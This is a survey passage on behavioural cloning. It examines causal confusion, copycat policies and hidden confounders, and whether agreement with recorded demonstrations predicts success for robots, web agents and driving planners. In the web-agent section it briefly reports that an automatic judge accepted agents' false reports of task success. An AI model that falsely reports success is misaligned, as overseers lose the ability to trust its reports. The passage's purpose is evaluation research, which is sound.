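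A policy that acts better with less information, or worse when its task gets easier, shows signs of having learned a shortcut. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly removed other vehicles from simulated traffic, which should make driving easier, and found that their policies drove worse. The policies apparently depended partly on vehicles that didn't matter. Training on more scenes taught them to ignore distant vehicles, but in near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle still appeared too late in their internal activations. The cloned policy's driving gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

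In practice, causal confusion and distribution shift combine to cause such failures, though researchers disagree about which to blame. A false cue does no harm while the demonstrator is acting, but it becomes dangerous when the policy's own actions break the link between the cue and the right response. More recordings of the same kind contain the same link, and a larger model can learn it as well as a small one.

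To find the real causes of the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs by hiding random subsets during training. They then ran it with different subsets and favoured those that earned the most reward. In two of the simpler tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of runs. Asking the expert what it would do in selected situations, instead of measuring reward, also helped in those tasks but failed in the video games. They suspect this is because "expert agreement is an imperfect proxy for true environmental rewards". Running the policy to measure reward requires a place where failed attempts are harmless, so the method can't be used on most roads or hospital wards.

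Better-chosen data can also help. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that has to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lies on top of it and vertically if another book does. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull usually happened against a white background. When tested against white, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time. It often failed because it pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. After the researchers identified the demonstrations causing the failures and rebalanced the dataset, success rose to 84%.

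In other cases, the best remedy is to withhold an input. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a small correction module to an existing robot policy. The module learns from moments when a human operator takes over, and its target is the operator's action minus the policy's action. If the module receives the policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action, and then has to learn the operator's whole action from a few takeovers. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the original policy succeeded 57.5% of the time. The module lowered the success rate to 40% with that input and raised it to 95% without it.

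Guo and colleagues prove that the first kind of module is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, however much data there is. Cloning from scratch might still work with enough takeovers, but the module is meant to work with fewer.

### Copying the previous action

The previous action is a particularly common misleading cue, because people usually keep doing what they were doing a fraction of a second earlier. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A policy can infer the previous action without a direct record of it. For example, two successive camera images can show that the car is slowing down, and therefore that the driver was probably braking.

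In a related failure called the inertia problem, a car stops and does not restart. A policy that observes the car's speed can learn that a stopped car tends to stay stopped. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and a camera records ten frames a second, only about one frame in 300 shows the driver pulling away, so a policy that never pulls away matches the driver in all the others. The same problem can keep a robot from ever starting its task.

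Copying is hard to detect with ordinary recordings because the past path usually predicts the future one. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) kept one second of recorded driving and changed the destination, so that the same history could lead to a left turn, a right turn, a lane change or straight ahead. They made 9,096 tests from 3,888 scenes this way and ran the planners in closed-loop simulation, with other cars reacting.

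| Training | Destinations | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | "Stuck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recorded only | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | Recorded only | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| Imitation | Recorded and new | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | Recorded and new | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

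The imitation planner arrived much less often when the destinations changed, as we would expect if it were copying. But the new routes may also have involved manoeuvres that were rarer in the training data, so copying may not explain the whole drop. The label "stuck" is also broad, covering every run that ended without the car arriving, colliding or leaving the road. It therefore includes cars that drove safely to the wrong place as well as cars that never restarted.

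Adding reinforcement learning almost eliminated the stuck runs, and more runs reached their destination. However, on the larger test, the share of runs that ended in a collision or off the road doubled from 24.5% to 49.1%. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the combined method as a significant improvement in safety.

One remedy is to hide the past from the policy. That fails when the task requires memory. For example, a robot typing a seven-digit password has to know how many buttons it has already pressed. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a policy's memory in this task by also training it to predict that number. The predictions became more accurate on unseen expert runs, but on the policy's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%.

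Mark and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with their length. Demonstrators who rarely make mistakes supply only a few of those histories, so more near-perfect demonstrations are unlikely to cover the rest. Training the policy to predict 50 actions at a time instead of 10 made its memory more reliable on its own runs, but did not fully solve the problem. A second remedy, which worked better, uses a vision-language model to pick out the few moments that matter, such as each button press, and shows the policy only those and the present. A clumsy run then looks to the policy much like a smooth one. On real robots, this method achieved success rates 70% higher than the best alternative they tested.

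A policy's history may also cause errors in ways other than copying. *MOON* (2026) studies agents that navigate by following verbal instructions, and finds that their stored images hurt their performance after a wrong turn, when they need to change course. Most of the harm remained when the researchers replaced the stored images with copies of the current image or with noise, so the content of the past images can't be the main cause. The researchers' remedy is to clear the history when an alarm signals a problem, without changing the policy.

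Researchers can also remove information about the previous action during training, which requires only recordings, or train a driving policy to predict its speed as an extra task. According to Guo and colleagues, each version of the problem has so far required either its own fix or expensive queries to the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version works for another.

### Facts that the demonstrator knew

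Sometimes the policy's inputs lack the information that guided the demonstrator. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drone footage of highway traffic. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind could see.

In the paper's numerical example, the right action depends on both the traffic and the light, and the light is on half the time regardless of the traffic. A driver who sees the light always acts correctly and scores 1. The footage doesn't show the light, so the driver appears to choose between two actions at random. A policy that reproduces those proportions exactly is right half the time and scores 0.5. More footage or a larger model would not raise that score, because the policy already agrees perfectly with the driver's recorded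 choices.

A causal graph shows when imitation remains possible. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

- traffic → action and traffic → outcome
- light → action and light → outcome
- action → outcome

If we delete the arrow from action to outcome, two routes still connect them, one through the traffic and one through the light. The policy can block the first by taking the traffic into account, but it can't block the second because the footage doesn't show the light. Zhang and colleagues prove that the graph guarantees successful imitation if and only if some set of recorded inputs blocks every remaining route. If the light affected the outcome only by influencing the driver, the graph would have no arrow from light to outcome, and a policy could achieve the driver's results without seeing the light.

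An extra input can also open a route. In an experiment based on recorded highway traffic, the graph contained this chain:

action ← light → braking of the car on the left ← weather → outcome

The light and the weather were both hidden, and normally unrelated. But if the car on the left brakes and the light doesn't explain it, bad weather probably does, so the light and the weather become related once the policy takes the braking into account. A policy that used only the speed of the car in front almost exactly reproduced the distribution of the driver's outcomes, with a distance of 0.0018. A policy that also used the left car's braking did worse, with a distance of 0.2937, even though the braking was informative about the driver's action.

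An engineer can therefore use the graph to choose inputs, but someone has to know the graph, and the records generally can't confirm it. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends this approach to long tasks. In simulated environments with hidden common causes, its two methods did much better than earlier causal methods, while every method that ignored causes learned nothing meaningful. The environments were designed to contain hidden causes, so the results don't show how often ordinary imitation fails for this reason.

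*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) also allows for noise that neither the expert nor the policy can see. It uses the earlier part of a trajectory as an instrument, meaning something that affects the policy's inputs but is unrelated to the hidden noise. The method outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks, but it still relies on an assumption about the noise. Recording the missing fact, such as the tail light or the severity of a patient's illness, is safer where possible.

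### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Hidden facts cause another problem for sequence models, which predict each action from all the earlier observations and actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random. But it processes its own choice as if the expert had made it, so it predicts the prize with certainty and gets the frog half the time.

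With repeated choices, the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Let θ be the best arm, a the arm pulled and o the result. A model that treats its own pull as the expert's updates its probabilities by the first rule below, when it should use the second:

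- P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that the model chose the action itself, without access to θ. The choice then carries no information about θ, so the factor P(a | θ) drops out.

Suppose the model begins with a probability of 20% for each arm, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best falls to about 8% under the second rule but rises to 33% under the first, because the first rule gives the model's own choice more weight than the failure to pay out. The model is then more likely to pull arm 3 again, which adds more false evidence. In three sample runs of 20 pulls for each rule, the model settled on the wrong arm twice with the first rule and found the best arm every time with the second. These runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains why the model gets stuck with the first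 rule.

Deleting past actions from the input, as one might do for a copycat, would not solve this problem, because a payout is useful only if the input also shows which arm the model pulled. Open-loop evaluation doesn't reveal the problem, because the expert made all the earlier choices in a recording. Those choices really are evidence about the hidden fact, so a model that uses them predicts the next action well. Ortega and colleagues say the same problem affects language models, since the text they have generated becomes part of the input for the next word.

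Their remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact states what they would have done. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the run continues from the model's own action. This resembles DAgger, but the expert is needed for a different reason. DAgger helps less as a clone's predictions approach perfection, whereas this bias remains however large the model or dataset is. The bias matters little if the observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

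Ortega and colleagues left open how to train such a policy from recordings alone. Once the model chooses differently from the expert, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Another recording may begin with the model's choice, but the prize may have been in a different box in that recording. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not solve this problem, so the engineer has to add assumptions about what the expert knew.

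## Do agreement scores predict success in robots and software agents?

Agreement scores usually improve as policies get better at a task, but they are unreliable for choosing between policies. Early evidence came from robomimic, a 2021 study by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues that examined checkpoints, the copies of a policy that engineers save at intervals during training. Cowling (2026) reports in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* that the study found the checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen demonstrations could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best checkpoint. Engineers still use such scores because each trial on a real robot takes minutes and someone has to reset the scene by hand.

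### 930 trials of one robot arm

Cowling tested how well agreement predicts success when a small robot arm has to pick out a green ball among two red ones and drop it in a basket. The robot trials came from Cowling's earlier *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026). A person had recorded 225 demonstrations by remote control. Cowling set aside 25 for testing and trained policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the others.

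Of the four families of policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 started from pretrained models. Cowling ran 82 checkpoints in 930 trials of up to 30 seconds each, with the balls in ten standard arrangements. The agreement score was the action error, which is the average gap between the policy's proposed joint movements and the demonstrator's in the 25 held-out recordings.

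| Policy | Rank correlation of error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among policies trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

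A rank correlation of −1 means that lower error always went with higher success, and 0 means no link. Extra demonstrations both lower the error and raise success. This alone would make the two correlated, so the first column of figures is less encouraging than it looks. Cowling therefore simulated results in which success depended only on the number of demonstrations. The simulated correlations were about the same as the real ones, so success could have been predicted just as well from the number of demonstrations each policy had trained on, without measuring agreement.

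The last column compares policies that had the same demonstrations but different random starting values. None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero, but most checkpoints had only ten trials, which weakens this evidence. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, ten trials measure it with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The success rates of ACT policies with the same demonstrations did not differ by more than chance, so there was no clear difference for the error to predict. SmolVLA provides stronger evidence, because its four policies with 200 demonstrations moved the arm at all in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials, yet their errors differed by only about 1%.

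The ranking reversed between families. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower error tended to succeed less often, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success. Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. ACT had the highest error, but its policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded in 37 of 40 trials.

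The +0.90 comes from ranking only five kinds of policy, and chance alone would produce a reversal this strong about once in 24 times. Cowling also measured each policy's error over the number of steps it executes between observations, which is 24 for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT. Predictions further ahead have larger errors, so this put ACT at a disadvantage. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both execute 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%.

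### Why the test misses an arm that never moves

The most common failure was that the arm never left its resting position. This happened in 96% of trials for Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings, in 47% for SmolVLA, and never for ACT or π0.5. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of trials and π0.5 in 73%, so this failure explains almost all of the gap between them.

Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure because the demonstrator always moved. The closest frames come from the short idle period before the demonstrator's first movement, when holding still is correct. A stuck policy also holds still, so it scores well on those frames, and no later frame shows an arm still at rest when it should have started moving. The stopped car that never restarts fails for much the same reason.

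Cowling removed the idle period from the recordings and retrained Diffusion Policy. Success rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, while the agreement scores got slightly worse. The two sets of scores come from different frames, so they aren't strictly comparable, but neither indicated such a large improvement. The Diffusion Policy checkpoints trained on the untrimmed recordings were also sensitive to lighting. They moved the arm in 2 of 50 trials in the usual dim light, but in 16 of 50 in a brighter room, which was closer to the conditions of the recordings. Held-out recordings from the original sessions could not reveal this sensitivity.

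The error correlated more strongly with success among trials in which the arm started than with how often the arm started. For SmolVLA, the correlations were −0.81 and −0.18, respectively. The −0.81 may mostly reflect the amount of data, because the error was almost perfectly correlated with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations.

Cowling proposes an extra test that shows each policy the opening frames of a recording and checks whether its actions would move the arm within the first second. That might catch this particular failure, but someone had to discover it on the robot before they could design the test.

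### Large improvements and small ones

Cowling's results come from one task on one arm in one laboratory, and a larger study in simulation was more favourable to agreement scores. In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 50 policies on 23 simulated kitchen tasks, using five model sizes, five dataset sizes from 50 to 2,900 demonstrations per task, and two sets of random starting values. Across the 50 policies, the rank correlation between action error and success was −0.98. All 40 increases in dataset size lowered the error and raised the success rate.

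The error also tracked differences in success that the number of demonstrations could not explain. In all ten comparisons on equal data, a model with 219 million parameters had both lower error and higher success than one with 44 million. Several differences from Cowling's study could explain this result. All 50 policies shared one architecture and one error measure, and each was tested in three rounds of 1,150 simulated trials instead of about ten real ones.

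Small improvements in error were still a poor guide to success. When Yang, Yang and colleagues extended the policy's memory from five steps to ten, the average error fell from 0.138 to 0.132, but success also fell, from 50.7% to 48.3%. This happened with both sets of starting values. A large drop in error is therefore reasonable evidence of progress within one design, but a slightly lower error does not show that one policy is better than another.

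The choice of score also matters. Many recent robot policies learn by removing random noise added to the demonstrator's actions during training. Their loss measures how well they remove noise at every level, not how accurate their final actions are. In Cowling's Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA runs, loss on the held-out demonstrations rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the final actions stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. In every case, the checkpoint with the lowest loss was the first one saved.

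*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports a similar result for a chess-playing robot in simulation. With 100 demonstrations, the held-out loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, but the policy never succeeded at that point. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had risen to 10%.

Agreement with the training demonstrations is even more misleading. Cowling's ACT policies trained on 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly but succeeded in 1 trial out of 40. Across all the ACT policies, those that fitted the same 12 demonstrations more closely tended to succeed less often, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between loss and success.

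### Equal success, unequal safety

If testers can run the policy, they can compare its success rate with the demonstrator's. This is better evidence than agreement on recordings, but it applies only to the conditions tested. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, studied a simulated humanoid that picks up a small parcel, turns it and slots it into a holder. The expert, a program, provided 297 demonstrations at speeds from half to double the normal speed. At normal speed, the expert and a policy trained on its demonstrations each succeeded in 100 of 100 trials. At double speed, the expert succeeded in 84 and the policy in 53.

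Double speed was still within the range of the demonstrations and applied only after the robot had grasped the parcel. Most of the policy's failures were misalignments during insertion. On the same 100 starting positions, only the expert succeeded in 42 cases and only the policy in 11, so the two often failed in different cases. Enwerem and colleagues also trained two more policies that differed only in their random starting values. These succeeded in 70 and 62 trials at normal speed and in 36 and 14 at double speed, so the perfect match at normal speed was partly luck.

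Success rates don't measure harm either. Few robot studies count unsafe actions, but *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) does. It tests a robot that learns a household task from one video of a person doing it. A human observer watched the robot attempt seven tasks and flagged unsafe actions, such as collisions and excessive force.

When the robot copied the person's movements directly, 13.4% of its actions were unsafe. Two policies trained by imitation had rates of 10.8% and 9.5%, but they learned from simulated movements that a planning program generated, and the researchers tested them only on placing objects and on opening and closing things. The full SafeMimic system, which tries variations on the human movement and uses a learned safety check to reject those likely to cause harm, had a rate of 0.6%.

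Direct copying failed mainly because a robot's body differs from a person's. In one task, the robot had to put a saucepan in a sink. With a human-like grip, its arm would have hit the edge of the sink, so it switched to gripping the pan from above. This was safer than copying the demonstrator more closely. The robot had to change its grip in six of the seven tasks.

Adding the safety check to direct copying cut unsafe actions to 0.5% but did little to improve success, and direct copying never completed a whole task. In the full system, 0.6% of actions were unsafe. That is not obviously a low risk, since it would give a 45% chance of at least one unsafe action over a hundred independent actions. A light bump and a dangerous collision also count the same in this measure.

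### Matching recorded clicks

Software agents operate websites and phone apps by clicking, typing and scrolling. Researchers often test them on Mind2Web (Deng et al., 2023), a collection of recorded human sessions on websites. The agent receives a saved page and the person's earlier actions, then proposes the next action. The step counts as correct if the agent chooses the same button or field as the person and does the same thing with it. The test then moves to the next recorded page, whatever the agent proposed. The agent gets credit for a task only if every step matches.

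*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) compared this test with performance on real websites, using the same 90 tasks apart from updated dates and replacements for tasks that no longer worked. It introduced SeeAct, an agent that used a model that could read screenshots. FLAN-T5-XL was a smaller model trained on the recorded clicks, so it was a behavioural clone.

| Agent | Completed on live websites | Every recorded step matched | At most one mismatch |
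|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 8.9% | 4.4% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4 | 13.3% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| SeeAct | 37.8% | 3.3% | 12.2% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating each button | 51.1% | 13.3% | 27.8% |

The clone agreed with people more often than SeeAct did, but it completed only 8 tasks, compared with 12 for GPT-4 and 34 for SeeAct. The difference between the clone and GPT-4 could be chance, but SeeAct's lead is too large for that. These results show that ranking agents by how often they match recorded clicks can put a less successful agent first. The models are now obsolete, so the figures are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

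### Many correct routes, one recording

People can complete most computer tasks in several ways, so a test that compares an agent's clicks with a person's recorded clicks penalises equally good alternatives, as tests against recorded driving paths do. To book a flight, one person enters the date first and another the destination. *Act2Intention* (2026) gives the example of a phone's own back button and the back button inside an app. Both may lead to the same screen, but if the person used one, the test marks the other as wrong.

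Mismatches with the recorded actions add up over a task. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but picks the recorded action only 90% of the time because other actions are equally good. On a task with eight steps, it has a 43% chance of matching every step (0.9⁸). A test that requires every step to match would therefore fail it on more than half its tasks. Like other open-loop tests, this one also doesn't show the consequences of real mistakes, so its score can be too high as well as too low.

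Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, combine these effects in one formula. Let M be the match rate, and let V be the probability that the agent takes an action that is correct but differs from the recorded one, both averaged over recorded situations. H is the maximum number of steps. C is the largest factor by which the agent is likelier to be in some situation than the records would suggest. The probability of completing the task is then at least

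1 − H × C × (1 − M − V)

The term in brackets is the rate of genuine mistakes. Suppose an agent matches 60% of recorded steps on an eight-step task, and C is 1, its lowest possible value. The formula guarantees success at least 20% of the time if another 30% of the agent's actions are correct alternatives, but it gives no guarantee if none are. The recordings supply M but not V, so the agreement score is the same in both cases. The formula also assumes that the agent never reaches a situation missing from the recordings, which is unlikely on a real website.

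Some researchers reduce the problem by recording more routes. *ElderBench* (2026) collects several human routes for each task and merges them into a map of screens and actions. An agent succeeds if it reaches the end by any route on the map. This gives credit for common alternatives, but not for a correct route that nobody recorded. *WebCanvas* (2024) instead runs agents on live websites and checks whether they reach the necessary intermediate states, whichever buttons they use.

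### Recent results on phones and websites

In *GUI-Libra* (2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues scored agents on 398 recorded phone steps and then tested them on AndroidWorld, a set of interactive phone tasks. The two sets of results were related, but only loosely. The GPT systems used a second model to locate buttons on the screen.

| System | Recorded steps matched | Interactive tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
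| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.8% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 61.3% | 48.7% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3% | 42.6% |

Across the 17 systems with both scores, the rank correlation between match rate and completion rate is about 0.79, so a very low match rate was a useful sign of a weak agent. But among six systems that matched between 56% and 60% of the recorded steps, completion rates ranged from 25.2% to 42.6%. Before correction, about 20% of the steps in the original phone dataset also had the wrong type of action or the wrong screen position, so an agent could lose points for a correct action.

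The link can weaken further when engineers train an agent specifically to match recorded actions. The GUI-Libra agents were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for choosing the recorded action. In runs with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, match rates and completion rates correlated at 0.89 across checkpoints. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.63, and performance on both tests got worse while the training reward kept rising. Each correlation is based on only a few checkpoints, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

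Live tests avoid the fixed route, but they have other problems. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) sampled 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recorded routes. They built a new test of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The best of six agents completed 61.3% of the tasks, and four completed about 30%, although developers had reported success rates close to 90% on an earlier test, WebVoyager.

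WebVoyager and the new test were both live, so that gap does not measure the difference between matching clicks and doing the job, as is sometimes assumed. WebVoyager's tasks were easier. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% on the new test. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to accept agents' false reports of success.

Judging whether an agent has completed a task remains difficult. GUI-Libra-8B completed 19.3% of the same 300 tasks according to one automatic judge and 36.7% according to another. Completion rates also don't measure the damage an agent does while working on a task. In the 2024 comparison on live websites, the researchers avoided tasks that required logging in, and a person watched each agent to stop it from placing orders or changing a user's profile. The scores therefore don't show how often an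 unsupervised agent would have done either.

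## Does driving like the recorded human mean driving safely?

A driving policy can plan almost the same path as a human and still crash when it drives, and a policy that plans a different path may drive well. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly compared closeness to the human path with how well policies drive, nearly always in simulation rather than by counting crashes on public roads. Closeness has proved useful for tracking progress within one design, but it is a poor way to choose between designs or to judge how safe a policy is.

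### Similar steering, different driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 policies to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator. The demonstrator was a program that knew the exact map and the position of every other road user. The researchers measured each policy's squared steering error on held-out recordings, then let it attempt 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training data. The policies only steered, and the demonstrator program set the speed.

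Among the half of the policies with the lowest steering error, the correlation between error and completed trips was only 0.39 in magnitude. Three policies had almost identical errors in the new town (0.0065 or 0.0066) but completed 1, 9 and 14 of their 25 trips. Of two other policies with similar errors, one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The policy that crashed made a large steering mistake at a turn, but it was too brief to raise the average error much.

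The choice of recordings mattered more than the formula for the error. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, the correlation rose to 0.77. These images resemble what the front camera would see if the car had turned off course, so the test partly covers steering back on course. Without the side cameras, the best alternative formula, which only compares whether the policy and the expert steer left, right or straight on, gave a correlation of 0.65.

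Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found an even weaker link in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, a harder test with longer urban routes and a driving score that also counts infractions. Two of the better error measures from the 2018 study had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with this score. A new measure reached 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in situations where the policy is uncertain. The researchers estimated this uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much its output varied. They also tuned how the measure combines several kinds of error, so 0.69 may be somewhat too high.

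### The planner closest to human paths

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), a larger comparison on data from real roads, found that a planner could match the human more closely than another planner and still drive worse. It used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. nuPlan's open-loop score measures how closely a planner's positions and headings over the next eight seconds match the human's. Its closed-loop score comes from letting the planner drive for 15 seconds, and combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, speed limits and comfort. In closed loop, the other cars either follow their recorded paths or react to the traffic ahead of them. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

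| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open is a small neural network that receives the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, but nothing about other vehicles. Of all the planners tested, it came closest to the human paths, yet it was among the worst at driving. In one scene, its plan followed the human's lane, but once it was driving, its small errors compounded and it eventually left the road. IDM, a simple set of rules for following the car ahead, took a different lane from the human in that scene. It lost points for this in the open-loop test but stayed on the road.

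PDM-Closed extends IDM by generating 15 possible paths at different speeds and positions in the lane, simulating them and choosing the one it scores highest. Its high closed-loop score is partly due to this scoring method, which closely resembles the benchmark's formula. IDM has no such advantage, but it still outscored every purely learned planner in the comparison.

PDM-Hybrid shows most clearly that agreement can improve without any change in driving. It follows PDM-Closed's plan for the first two seconds, then uses a learned correction to bring the rest closer to what a human would do. The correction doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, but had no effect on the car's driving, because the simulator's controller used only the first two seconds of each plan before the planner made a new one. Agreement can also rise when driving gets worse. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum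 acceleration by 90%, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score in reacting traffic fell from 77 to 54.

Even perfect agreement with the recorded path did not give a perfect driving score. Part of the loss came from the simulator's controller, which sometimes drifted off the path. The score was probably lower in reacting traffic because a replay can't respond, as the human driver would have, when other cars behave differently from the recording.

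A high closed-loop score does not prove that a planner is safe either. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) reports that PDM-Closed scored 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenes but only 42 on a set of rare ones, while PDM-Open fell from 54 to 25. In scenes with jaywalkers, PDM-Closed did worse than plain IDM because it judged its possible speeds over only the next two seconds. Closed-loop testing gave the better ranking of PDM-Closed and PDM-Open, but scores on ordinary scenes did little to predict how either would cope with unusual ones.

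### Planning without seeing the road

If most recorded driving is uneventful, a policy can match it without perceiving the road. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested a small network called Ego-MLP on nuScenes, a widely used set of real driving recordings. Ego-MLP receives the car's speed, acceleration and turning information and a navigation command such as "turn left", but no camera images and no information about the road or other vehicles.

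Ego-MLP's planned paths were on average 0.35 metres from the human's, compared with 0.46 metres for UniAD and 0.37 metres for VAD, two leading systems that used cameras as well as the car's motion. A second standard measure, the share of plans that would hit a recorded vehicle or other obstacle, was 0.37% for both Ego-MLP and UniAD and 0.33% for VAD. On these two measures, a policy without cameras looked about as good as systems that had them.

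This happens because the car is driving straight in 73.9% of the recordings, so continuing its present motion usually predicts well what the human did next. Policies that copy the previous action have a closely related problem. Li and colleagues also replaced VAD's camera views with blank images. It could no longer detect anything around it, but its plans hardly changed. When they instead gave it a false speed of 100 metres per second, its plans became wildly impractical.

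Li and colleagues counted how often a plan crossed the edge of the road, and found a difference that the usual measures, including average distance from the human's path, had not shown. The rate was 2.9% for Ego-MLP and 1.6% for UniAD. Some of the marked edges are safe to cross, so not every crossing is dangerous, but one would expect this kind of mistake from a policy that can't see the road.

### Checking plans against rules

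One response is to keep the recordings but stop using the human's path as the standard. NAVSIM does this with a formula:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

A plan that causes a collision or leaves the road can therefore score zero, no matter how comfortable it is or how closely it resembles the human's. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published scores of this kind with results from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes in CARLA.

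For path error, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score across seven methods (p = 0.43). A negative correlation is expected, since lower error should go with better driving, but chance alone would often produce one this large. The seven pairs of values printed in the paper give a correlation of about −0.14 instead. Without the worst method, the correlation becomes +0.37, meaning that larger errors went with better driving. Seven methods are too few to show whether path error and the closed-loop score are linked.

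The NAVSIM score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods (p = 0.002). Most of this predictive power seems to come from the progress part, which alone had a correlation of 0.83. The collision part had a correlation of only 0.45, which is compatible with no link given that there were only eight methods. Collision scores ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5, so they differed little between methods. The methods also used different networks and sensors, and a single model's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs.

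Bench2Drive's main score measures progress as well as safety. It is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hits a pedestrian but finishes its route scores 50, which is higher than the 40 given to a car that stops safely after 40% of the route. In the version used for the path-error comparison, driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.7, the same penalty as running a red light.

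SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight methods and ranked third on NAVSIM, but fifth in closed loop on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for slow driving. But they also say that slow driving is reported separately under the version of the rules used for these eight methods, so that explanation is uncertain. Whatever the cause, the lower rank does not necessarily mean that SafeDrive was more dangerous.

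### Making one design larger

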